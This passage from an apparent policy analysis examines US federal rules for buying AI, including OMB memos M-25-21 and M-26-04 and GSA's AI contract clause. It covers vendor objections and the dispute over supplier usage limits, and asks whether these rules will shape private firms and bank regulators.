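| A record of each flag and the factors behind it | Human review and appeals | The vendor |
| A way to switch off the flags without stopping claims | Fail-safe, or ending use | The vendor |
| Notice of significant changes | New assessments | The vendor and the developer |

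The scoring threshold is easy to overlook. If the vendor lowered it to catch more fraud, the tool would also flag more honest people, even though the model hadn't changed.

If the developer updated its language model overnight, the tool would flag the same claims but might explain them in more alarming language. An investigator who read "shares an address with six other claimants" on Monday might read "address linked to suspected fraud ring" on Tuesday. The vendor can promise to warn the agency about such updates only if the developer tells the vendor about them.

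In *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild advises contractors to put the government's documentation and quality requirements into their own contracts with model developers. This should work well when the contractor is an important customer, but a small contractor may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Some of the information has to come from the agency rather than the vendor. If the old claims came from the agency, its own investigators know best why they labeled certain ones fraudulent. The agency also has to decide what happens after a claim is flagged.

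### What M-26-04 adds for language models

On 11 December 2025, OMB added rules for buying large language models, whether or not their use is high-impact. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against what he called "woke AI". The order has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
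- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Any solicitation or order for a language model after that date must include contract requirements on these principles. Agencies must ask the vendor for at least four things:

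1. an acceptable use policy, which says what people may and may not do with the model
2. a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes training, risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Most large developers already have these. In the fraud example, the vendor could probably get the first three from the developer's website and set up an email address for the fourth. M-26-04 wouldn't cover the scoring model, which isn't a language model, unless the agency chose to apply the memo to it. The memo would cover the model that writes the explanations, because agencies must also request this information when a language model is part of another product. Truth-seeking matters more than neutrality here, since the main danger is an explanation that the claim doesn't support.

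An agency can ask the company for more information if it thinks the use requires it. This can include the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers, details of any training done outside the United States or changes made to satisfy foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. One such test compares the quality of the model's answers to paired prompts, such as requests for a speech in favor of each party's tax policy.

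M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems or to a contractor's incidental use of AI. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source license, though they should check those models before use. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo only requires vendors to provide information and does not ban any particular model. That is mostly right, but OMB also told agencies that they should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". An agency could then end a contract if the vendor refused to fix a violation.

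According to a critique on the legal site Lawfare, vendors can evaluate their own models and existing contracts get a "free pass". The first objection is fair, because a vendor can choose tests on which its model does well. The second is a little too strong, because agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. However, "where practicable" gives agencies ample room to wait until then.

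### What OMB requires, recommends and leaves to agencies

The vendor's burden depends heavily on whether OMB told agencies to include a term in the contract or just suggested it.

| What the vendor may have to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Accept terms on intellectual property, government data, privacy and lock-in | Required, where applicable |
| Give the agency access and time for testing | Required |
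| Support the seven minimum practices | Required for high-impact uses |
| Provide the four basic items for a language model | Agencies must request them |
| Describe where the training data came from | Recommended, though agencies need a summary for high-impact assessments |
| Give notice of new AI features | Recommended |
| Monitor performance and reverse bad updates | Recommended |
| Provide extra information about a language model | Agency decides |
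| Meet a particular accuracy standard | Agency decides |
| Disclose AI used to perform other work | Agency decides |
| Pass the terms on to subcontractors, or fix problems for free | Agency decides; OMB set no rule |

The requirements in the last row can be expensive to meet. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a purchasing instruction with the same title as M-26-04, introduced a contract clause that goes well beyond OMB's minimum. The clause applies to AI systems in general as well as language models, and contractors must pass it on to subcontractors at every tier. They must correct repeated inaccuracies and systematic bias at no extra cost, give advance notice of important changes, and check every year that the system still complies. A contractor that has modified another company's model must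 also explain, on request, what it changed and how that could affect the model's behavior.

If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the Department of Energy can withhold payment, suspend parts of the tool and record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation. The department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, until it issues further guidance.

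The Pentagon took a looser approach, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Its memo of 20 October 2026 has templates for choosing documentation requirements, writing solicitations and drafting contracts. The military services and other parts of the department can adapt the language to the context and risk of each purchase. That flexibility may produce better contracts, but a vendor could see different terms from the Army and the Navy.

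### Vendors' objections

The complaint with the best evidence is that agencies make different demands. A company that sells the same language model to the Department of Energy and the Pentagon may have to prepare two sets of documents and accept two sets of penalties. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has also issued its own instruction on buying AI. The Federation of American Scientists found that AI guidance added to ordinary purchasing rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to follow, especially on when to assess risks.

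OMB reasonably says that a fraud tool and a tutorial chatbot don't need the same safeguards, but that doesn't explain why contract terms should differ between agencies buying the same thing for the same purpose. Officials don't seem to want this variety. At all the agencies GAO studied, they said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would benefit from vetted contract terms. M-25-22 called for a shared online collection of sample clauses and other tools, but only for the executive branch. Four agencies in GAO's review weren't prepared to contribute because their policies didn't require them to record what they had learned.

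The Software & Information Industry Association suggested in comments to OMB that agencies use existing standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. This would reduce duplicate paperwork. Tools would still need testing, because a vendor can follow a good general process and sell one that performs badly on a particular agency's claims.

Vendors also worry about trade secrets. In *U.S. Chamber comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, the Chamber of Commerce argued that agencies shouldn't request specific training data. It said that officials couldn't review it all, that it wouldn't answer their questions about the model's output, and that both the data and the weights are trade secrets. The Chamber proposed relying on existing disclosure documents instead.

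The Chamber is right that few agencies could learn much from billions of pages of training text, but its argument is weaker for a specialized tool. If the fraud model was trained mostly on investigations of group homes, that would help explain why it keeps flagging shared addresses. To learn this, the agency needs an honest description of the data but usually doesn't need the files themselves.

OMB has largely accepted the objection to demanding model weights. M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid requiring them, or other sensitive technical data, where practicable. Under M-25-22, a vendor's contract can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the agency doesn't have to give them to the vendor's competitors. Testing on the agency's own data is a good compromise because it can show how often the tool is wrong without revealing how it works.

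Some vendors object to being held responsible for other companies' models. OMB acknowledged in M-26-04 that the information a reseller can provide depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate, and it told agencies to take this into account. It didn't say what an agency should do if the developer refuses. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that contractors have made a similar complaint about GSA's proposed AI clause.

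The agency needs someone to be responsible for the whole product, and the vendor chose the model. The agency could fairly require the vendor to test the finished tool, disclose its own changes and pass on any warnings it gets. It is much less reasonable to make a small reseller guarantee how a developer trained a model that the reseller has never been able to inspect.

The cost to small firms is hard to judge because OMB didn't estimate it in M-25-22 or M-26-04. Much of the compliance work is about the same whatever the size of the contract. If preparing the documents took 300 hours at $100 an hour, the $30,000 cost would be 15% of a $200,000 contract but 0.3% of a $10 million one. Large companies are also more likely to have later sales in which they could reuse the documents.

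A small firm has to pay for the paperwork before it knows whether it has won the contract. OMB can reply that it asked agencies to seek out new entrants and keep safeguards proportionate to the risk, and that the minimum documents for a language model often exist already. Small firms may also gain later from the rules on portability and lock-in, which make it easier for an agency to leave a large incumbent. Agencies could help by asking all bidders for a short summary and requiring the full documents only from the winner, as long as they still test the leading products before choosing.

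## The General Services Administration's AI contract clause

OMB left agencies to write many of their own contract terms, but the General Services Administration (GSA) writes terms that other agencies use. GSA runs shared contracts that the whole government can order from. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of commercial suppliers with which GSA has already negotiated terms. A company that sells a chatbot to the Agriculture Department may therefore do so on GSA's terms.

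GSA can also change the terms for every Schedule supplier at once, through a mass modification called a "refresh". The law firm Bradley (2026) warned suppliers that when GSA added its new AI clause through a refresh, they would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, now covers large language models (LLMs) that handle government data. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, called it the first acquisition regulation clause specifically about AI systems.

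### A contract term before it is a regulation

An agency normally changes its purchasing regulations by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule. A **deviation** lets it use new contract language before finishing that process. GSA announced the AI clause as a deviation on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers, who sign for the government, could use the clause immediately and can add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause remains GSA policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which will involve another round of public comments. In the meantime, suppliers have to comply with a text that may well change again.

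The date of the first draft is somewhat unclear. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA dates it to January 2026. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare describe a January draft and another in March in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026), but they compare only the March draft with what came later.

GSA almost certainly published the first public draft on 6 March. It labeled that text February 2026, and contractors' lawyers treated it as new when it came out. Hagan (2026) writes in *GSA Pushes Proposed AI Clause to Refresh #32* that GSA "quietly slipped in" the clause when it updated an existing post about Refresh 31. If the original post went up in January, that would explain the earlier date.

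GSA first planned to add the clause to all Schedule contracts through Refresh 31, then postponed it to Refresh 32 after suppliers objected. It published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, held a listening session on 14 July and took comments until 3 August. GSA planned to add the final version through Refresh 34 on 6 November.

### What changed between March and October

| | 6 March draft | 17 June revision | October text |
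|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | LLM products the government buys, including document tools, if the LLM is a material feature |
| Use of data | No training on government data; staff may view it only when strictly necessary | Adds a ban on selling data; automated processing without human review | Lets hosting, support, security and maintenance providers access data as far as necessary |
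| Intellectual property | Government owns its data and custom work, and may use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" | Government may use the LLM only for the contract's purposes; contractor keeps its "background data" | Background data also includes material developed independently of the contract |
| Upstream providers | Contractor answers for every provider's compliance | Separate terms for four kinds of provider | Terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
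| Reporting | Confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Adds known breaches of the clause by suppliers, also within 72 hours | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
| American-made AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | "Maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components |
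| Unbiased AI | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Names the methods by which contractors might embed partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |

The clause's scope narrowed considerably between the March draft and the October version. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it. A consulting firm whose staff used a chatbot to edit a report would have had to list the chatbot. The October clause excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the government receives or accesses them or the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

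The October scope is wider than the June one in one respect, however. The June scope exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors, but the October scope expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. That probably includes office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, which most agencies use.

The data rules protect more than the text that officials type. GSA added a definition of "government usage context", which means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, if an agency suddenly sent thousands of questions about one foreign port every night, a log of the topics and times could reveal a lot about its nonpublic activities, even if nobody ever saw the questions.

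The June draft called for "eyes off" controls that stop people from viewing government data at all, but vendor engineers who can't see a bad answer will have trouble working out what caused it. GSA's October allowance for support and maintenance providers should help.

GSA twice revised its rules for upstream providers. In March it made the contractor responsible for any company whose AI it used. In June it divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate terms for each role. A company with several roles would have been subject to the terms for each. By October GSA had dropped the roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must now pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM processing government data.

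In the fraud example, the clause would not cover the model that scores claims, because that model isn't an LLM. The clause would probably cover the LLM that explains each flag. If the LLM's developer runs it on its own servers, the developer receives claimants' data and the vendor has to pass the terms on to the developer. If the vendor downloads an open model and runs it itself, the publisher never sees a claim and has no duties under the contract. The vendor is still responsible for complying with the clause, and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

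The June draft also partly defined American AI, which OMB had left undefined. Its criteria bar companies subject to an adversary government's influence from developing the core model. A US company's fraud tool built on a Chinese laboratory's free model would probably fail. In October GSA excused contractors from passing the foreign-control terms down for fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. The exemption does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. Many models loosely called open source are open-weight models.

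The terms on unbiased AI changed the most. In March, GSA gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. It removed the example in June but extended the ban on partisan judgments to system prompts and reference documents, which the contractor often chooses. GSA cut most of this in October. It kept the right to test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content". It can also now suspend use of the LLM "at any time", whereas in June it could suspend use only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

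The penalties became more predictable. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the unbiased AI principles owed the "reasonable" cost of removing the system, with no upper limit. In *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), Crowell & Moring welcomed the June version, which provided for a cap, written notice and a chance to fix the problem. GSA left the size of the cap blank in June and set it at 25% of the affected order's value in October.

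### What industry objected to

The March draft surprised many suppliers. GSA had spent about a decade trying to match ordinary commercial software terms, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, and the draft clearly departed from that approach. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, found "several serious deficiencies" that would undermine both the clause's aims and the president's AI policy.

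Reactions to the clause had improved by summer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and the softer rule on foreign AI (PSC (2026)). But GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, and the most common complaint was about control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor operating someone else's model can't guarantee the model is neutral or stop the developer's staff from reviewing content.

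Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, went furthest by asking GSA to withdraw the clause. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. Microsoft was also worried about how the clause would affect third-party and open models.

Companies disagreed about who should carry the duties instead. BSA, a software industry association, wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers and apply it to service providers only when they build custom systems for the government (BSA (2026)). Nvidia wanted almost the opposite, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". As Will reported, it said that publishers of open models may never receive any government data, and that the June terms would shut those models out of federal contracts because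 their publishers couldn't comply.

Nvidia's argument was the better one for a clause about safeguarding data, and GSA largely adopted it. The other main requests had mixed results:

| Request | Who made it | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Attach duties to data, not authorship | Nvidia | Largely adopted |
| Protect records that reveal how the government works | Jessica Tillipman, George Washington University | Adopted in very similar terms |
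| Remove or narrow the unbiased AI principles | Companies and civil liberties groups | Mostly adopted |
| Fix unworkable terms for open-weight developers | Professional Services Council | Partly adopted; foreign-control terms still apply |
| Widen the exception for commercial products | BSA | GSA went the other way on document tools |
| Phase the clause in | Professional Services Council | GSA allowed three weeks before it took effect |
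| Withdraw the clause | Palantir | Rejected |

The clearest sign of influence is the definition of usage context. At the July session, Tillipman, who runs the university's program on procurement law, proposed a three-part test of whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer that from several records together. GSA's definition uses nearly the same criteria.

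### What still worried people in October

Tillipman's reaction to the cuts in the unbiased AI terms was "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. But GSA can't drop the subject altogether, because the president's executive order still applies. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles if GSA asks.

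Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a company because they disliked its model's answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw less room for political misuse than before, though he thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". These concerns are reasonable, since GSA can run its own tests and suspend a vendor's LLM at any time. GSA also reserved the right in the March draft to keep its tests secret, which would make a bad result hard to dispute.

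The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw "many improvements" but said several terms could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will's questions, and Microsoft declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether the October text satisfied the companies that had objected most strongly.

### The clause and the seven minimum practices

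GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect data, but it also affects how a contractor manages a model. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) described the June version as covering "ethical artificial intelligence (AI) development" as well as data and intellectual property. An agency with a high-impact use would still have to do most of the work that M-25-21 requires:

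| Minimum practice | What the clause asks of the contractor | What it leaves to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Allow the government to run its own automated tests | Choosing realistic cases and deciding what result is good enough |
| Impact assessment | Supply documents on request | Writing the assessment and accepting the risk |
| Monitoring | Report changes that make the model less truthful, more biased or less safe | Checking what happens to the people affected |
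| Operator training | Give guidance where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the LLM | Training the staff |
| Human oversight and fail-safe | Accept suspension at any time | Reviewing decisions and knowing when to suspend |
| Human review and appeals | No specific duty | All of it |
| Feedback | In the March draft, provide a channel for the government's complaints | Hearing from the public |

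GSA passes monitoring on to contractors more fully than any other practice. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The June draft also required the contractor to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and to provide access to the new one while the old one was still running. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this combination of notice, access and tests run by the buyer is more useful than notice alone, and recommends copying it in private contracts.

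The benefits agency could use that period to run 500 old flags through both versions of the language model that writes its explanations. Suppose 5 of the old version's explanations made an accusation that the claim didn't support, and 20 of the new version's did. With 6,700 flags a year, unsupported accusations would rise from about 67 to 268. The agency could refuse the update or tell investigators to ignore the explanations until the developer fixed them. Without overlapping access, it would probably learn of the problem from investigators or claimants.

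To meet the seven-day deadline reliably, a contractor needs to test each new version for bias and accuracy, keep records of its suppliers' changes and make someone responsible for telling the government. Some small vendors may not manage risk this way now. But in both the March and June drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that didn't look for problems would have had nothing to report. The government's right to run its own tests is the best protection against this, if agencies have people who can run them.

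The March draft came closest to supporting the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. In it, GSA asked contractors for any information an agency needed to complete the assessment. GSA also wanted reasoning systems to summarize their intermediate steps and cite their sources, which would help a human reviewer check an answer. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement was still objecting that contractors couldn't force developers to disclose those steps.

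One advantage of the clause over M-25-21 is that it doesn't depend on a high-impact label. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had bought its clinicians' chat tools on these terms, the supplier would have had to warn it about an update that made the tools less truthful, even though the department never labeled them high-impact. However, the clause would not have required anyone to check the notes.

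### When a supplier has its own limits

AI companies often forbid some lawful uses of their models. Early in 2026, this led to a conflict between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

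GSA's March draft, published soon afterward, contained very similar language. It gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose", and it barred an AI system from refusing to produce output because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". The timing and wording suggest a connection, but they don't prove that GSA wrote the terms in response to the dispute.

GSA narrowed the license in June but left the ban on refusals largely unchanged, according to Letson and colleagues. The October clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, as Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

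The government has a fair argument for wanting control. Congress and the courts can hold officials to account for how they use AI, but nobody elected the people who write a company's usage policy. A company could also change its policy during a contract. An agency that investigates child abuse or terrorism can't rely on a tool that refuses to summarize disturbing evidence. GSA also specified in March that the ban didn't require developers to retrain models, so they could have kept any caution they had built in during training.

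But a lawful use can still be a bad idea. Suppose the developer of the fraud tool's language model forbids customers from using its explanations as the sole reason to stop a payment, because the model sometimes invents details. An agency could call that policy discretionary and insist on the use anyway. M-25-21 should prevent this if the agency labels the use high-impact and carries out the practices properly, but agencies have not always done so. When an agency fails to, the developer's limit might be the only safeguard claimants have.

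Purchasing terms can also affect customers outside government. A developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions might relax its rules for everyone, and rivals with fewer limits would have an advantage in bidding. The same developer might also extend its better testing and change notices to everyone. The March draft could have encouraged both outcomes, because GSA wanted a warning whenever a contractor weakened its safety guardrails but also wanted to stop contractors from enforcing some of their own limits.

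Agencies would do better to treat a limit based on what a model can't do reliably as technical advice, and to ask about other limits before they sign. An agency that can't accept a company's policy can then buy from someone else. The order on Anthropic went much further, since it also applied to agencies that had no dispute with the company. The narrower license in the June draft is a better approach. An agency that bought an LLM to summarize benefit claims could not use that license to justify using the LLM for surveillance, even if the surveillance was lawful.

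## Whether federal practice sets the standard for regulated firms

A company that sells AI to the government encounters M-25-21 through its contract. A bank that only lends to the public has no such contract, and OMB excluded rules for private-sector AI from the memo. A footnote refers regulators to an older memorandum that takes a very different approach.

### What OMB tells regulators

OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), or M-21-06, dates from the end of the first Trump administration. It covers AI developed and used outside the federal government and excludes the government's own AI, so its scope is roughly the reverse of M-25-21's.

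The two memos also have different starting points. An agency that finds its own use of AI high-impact must carry out the minimum practices or stop using it. A regulator following M-21-06 first considers whether private AI needs a new rule. It identifies the problem, checks whether existing federal, state or local law already addresses it, and weighs the costs and benefits of each option, including doing nothing. OMB warned regulators against "a precautionary approach" that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard".

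M-21-06 has ten principles, on subjects including public participation, fairness, disclosure and safety. For firms, the most important idea is probably that regulators should compare AI with whatever it would replace, including on discrimination. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly turn down 8% of the people who would have repaid, and a model wrongly turns down 6%. The model still makes mistakes, but OMB's view was that if AI lowers a risk, the rules "presumably should permit that application".

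OMB also wanted regulators to match their response to the risk. For low-risk AI, a regulator might only require disclosure or educate consumers. For higher-risk AI, it should consider backup systems and how people would detect and repair errors. Regulators must generally prefer voluntary standards, which industry and other groups write together. They can also offer pilot programs that exempt a company from some rules while it experiments.

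A regulator that wanted every lender to adopt the seven minimum practices would therefore need to explain why. In M-21-06, OMB told agencies to seek consistent ways of managing risk for similar AI in different sectors, so the regulator could argue that a federal loan model and a bank's loan model are similar enough to be managed in the same way. It would still have to show that the benefits of a rule justified the costs.

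### Grants

*One Bad NOFO* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) points out that OMB's M-25-21 does not apply to grant programs, and neither did M-24-10. If a state bought a fraud-flagging tool with a federal grant, OMB's rules wouldn't require the state to test the tool or offer appeals, although a federal agency using the same tool would have to do both.

HUD, the federal housing department, gave public housing officials crime-reduction grants that they could spend on security cameras. Reporters found that some officials had used the cameras to track tenants with facial recognition and had used footage of lease violations to justify evictions. Members of Congress asked HUD to intervene, but the officials had not broken any grant rules. HUD banned automated surveillance in later grants.

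Agencies can write such conditions into any discretionary grant. To find out how often they do, Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 non-defense funding notices from 2009 to 2024 for terms such as "machine learning". They read the 633 matches and found that 407 concerned AI. Only nine grant programs had AI-specific conditions or selection criteria.

Many of those notices came out before OMB had written any minimum practices, so the figure of nine is weak evidence about OMB's influence. Agencies' plans for following M-24-10 are better evidence. OMB exempted grants in 2024 but suggested that agencies could apply the practices to them voluntarily. Bateyko and Levy read 22 agencies' plans and found only two mentions of grants, both cursory. They did find one notice, from January 2025, in which the National Institute of Justice used language drawn from M-24-10 to ask applicants to identify risks to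 safety and rights.

Voluntary borrowing happens, but officials in the same government seldom did it, even with OMB's encouragement. Private firms are further removed from OMB, though they have more reason to worry about lawsuits.

### The argument that firms will follow anyway

Less than three weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, the accounting and consulting firm PwC predicted in *Federal guidance sets the standard for Trust AI* (2025) that the memo would "set the tone for the private sector as well" and told businesses to plan accordingly.

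Other commentators made weaker claims. In *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement* (National Law Review, 2025), the law firm Epstein Becker Green called the guidance "transferable" to private companies. Dennis Hirsch told the IAPP that the memos begin to show that responsible AI governance "is not completely out the window", which is a reason for companies not to abandon it. In *Watch What The Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* (IR Global, 2025), a health care lawyer suggested that companies could draw on the seven practices because they "describe actions to be taken", though no law requires companies to follow them. Showing that many firms will use the memo is much harder than showing that a firm could.

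Together, these writers supply the parts of an argument:

1. Firms want a federal benchmark for managing AI risk.
2. Vendors that adapt their products for the government will sell the same products to private customers.
3. Regulators and courts will come to treat the minimum practices as reasonable care.
4. Firms will therefore adopt the practices, even if they never sell to the government.

The first and third steps are mostly PwC's. The second follows from Quinn Anex-Ries's point to the IAPP that companies will have to build products to the government's rules if they want its business. PwC compared M-25-21 with its own AI framework, concluded that the memo would "echo and validate" that framework, and recommended its own software for putting the practices in place. Its prediction may still be right, but PwC would have had little commercial reason to tell clients that they could ignore the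 memo.

### Firms had other models to copy

Friedler and Selbst make a more careful case for copying OMB. They argue that a large company working in many fields has much the same problem as the government, since its ethical principles are too vague to follow and its products are too varied for a single detailed rulebook. They also think OMB's memos have more democratic legitimacy than the frameworks companies sell, because OMB sought public input and administrations of both parties kept most of the result.

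Companies have good reason to read the memos, but Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, one of Friedler and Selbst's examples of a similar document, dates from June 2022, nearly two years before M-24-10. Firms could also use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a voluntary federal guide from 2023 meant for private companies from the start. Epstein Becker Green noticed that OMB's practices closely follow that framework, although M-25-21 doesn't cite it.

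The overlap makes influence hard to prove. A bank that lists its AI systems, tests them and assigns someone to oversee them might be following OMB, NIST, Microsoft or its own habits. A company policy would be better evidence if it cited M-25-21 or used the memo's more distinctive features, such as the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact or the duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. None of the advisers named a company that had done either, which is unsurprising because they wrote their articles within four months of the memo.

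Firms that did follow PwC's advice would also adopt only some of the practices. PwC lists 13 components of its framework and finds 12 of them in M-25-21, with the other one implied. It didn't check whether those components cover all the practices in M-25-21. They include practices that help a company control its own systems, but none is specifically about appeals or public feedback, which let outsiders challenge a decision. PwC's suggested first steps for companies also omit both.

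### Would vendors sell everyone the same product?

Some of what a vendor builds for the government could also benefit other customers. If the vendor of the fraud tool adds a log of the factors behind each flag, it could easily include the log in the version it sells to insurers. The same goes for an off switch, a threshold that the customer can adjust, or better instructions for investigators.

Most of the minimum practices, however, have to be carried out by the organization using the AI. An insurer that buys the improved tool still decides whether anyone reads a flagged claim before refusing it, how long the reviewer gets, whether anyone checks the log, and what the customer can do about a mistake. Vendors can also sell different products to government and private customers, as cloud companies do when they run separate versions of their services for government.

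Unlike M-25-21, two older federal purchasing programs give suppliers a credential that private buyers can ask about. Under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, a vendor gets an authorization that other agencies can reuse and that it can mention to any customer. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program gives contractors a defined level to reach, and for more sensitive work an outside assessor may have to confirm that they have reached it.

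M-25-21 gives vendors nothing similar to show, because the high-impact label applies to one agency's use of a product. If a benefits agency finds that a fraud tool works on its claims, the tool may still not work on an insurer's. An insurer could ask to see the test results, but the agency doesn't have to publish them. If government purchasing changes what private customers get, it will more likely do so through specific contract terms, such as advance notice of model updates.

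### What bank regulators did a year later

Banking is a good test of the prediction about regulators, because banks have used statistical models for decades and government examiners regularly check how banks manage them. On 17 April 2026, a year after M-25-21, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on managing these models.

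Bank regulators could have borrowed from OMB's memo M-25-21 when they changed their model risk guidance, but there is little sign that they did. In its bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC credited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, and didn't mention M-25-21.

The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), differs from M-25-21 in several important ways:

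| | M-25-21, for agencies | 2026 guidance, for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Comply, obtain a waiver or stop using the AI | Not enforceable |
| What makes a system important | Its effect on rights, safety or access to services | Its effect on the bank's business and finances |
| Testing before use | Required | Usual, but urgent business needs can justify an exception |
| Independent review | Comments from someone who did not help develop the AI | Challenge by experts with the standing to get a model changed |
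| Monitoring | Periodic, "where feasible" | Depends on the model and its importance |
| People affected | Appeals and feedback, where appropriate | No equivalent |
| Generative AI | Covered | Not covered |

The regulators wrote that a bank's failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

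The bank regulators' guidance is weaker than M-25-21 in some respects, but it describes "effective challenge", in which reviewers have enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about changes. A bank that replaced this with OMB's version of review would have a worse review process.

The biggest difference is whose losses count. A bank with $200 billion in assets might make $20 million a year in small emergency loans, using a model that screens 20,000 applicants and rejects 8,000 of them. The loans amount to 0.01% of the bank's assets, so the bank could well decide that the model is immaterial, although materiality also depends on a model's purpose, and managing credit risk is a serious one. The bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than keep track of it and monitor its performance. The lending model would be high-impact under OMB's definition, because it decides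 whether 20,000 people can get credit. Conversely, a model that estimates losses on the bank's bonds could be highly material without deciding anything about a customer.

The bank guidance offers some evidence that firms follow documents that don't bind them. The regulators' previous guidance, from 2011, was not a regulation either, but banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). PwC expects M-25-21 to affect suppliers too.

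The 2011 guidance came from the agencies that examine banks, so a bank that ignored it could expect questions at its next examination. OMB does not examine banks, and firms have much less reason to adopt a document their examiners have never mentioned than one their examiners use.

### Lending and discrimination

Five days after the bank guidance came out, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that affects credit models more directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the bureau's Regulation B implements the act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Regulation B had for decades recognized an "effects test", under which a lender's practice could break the law because of its results.

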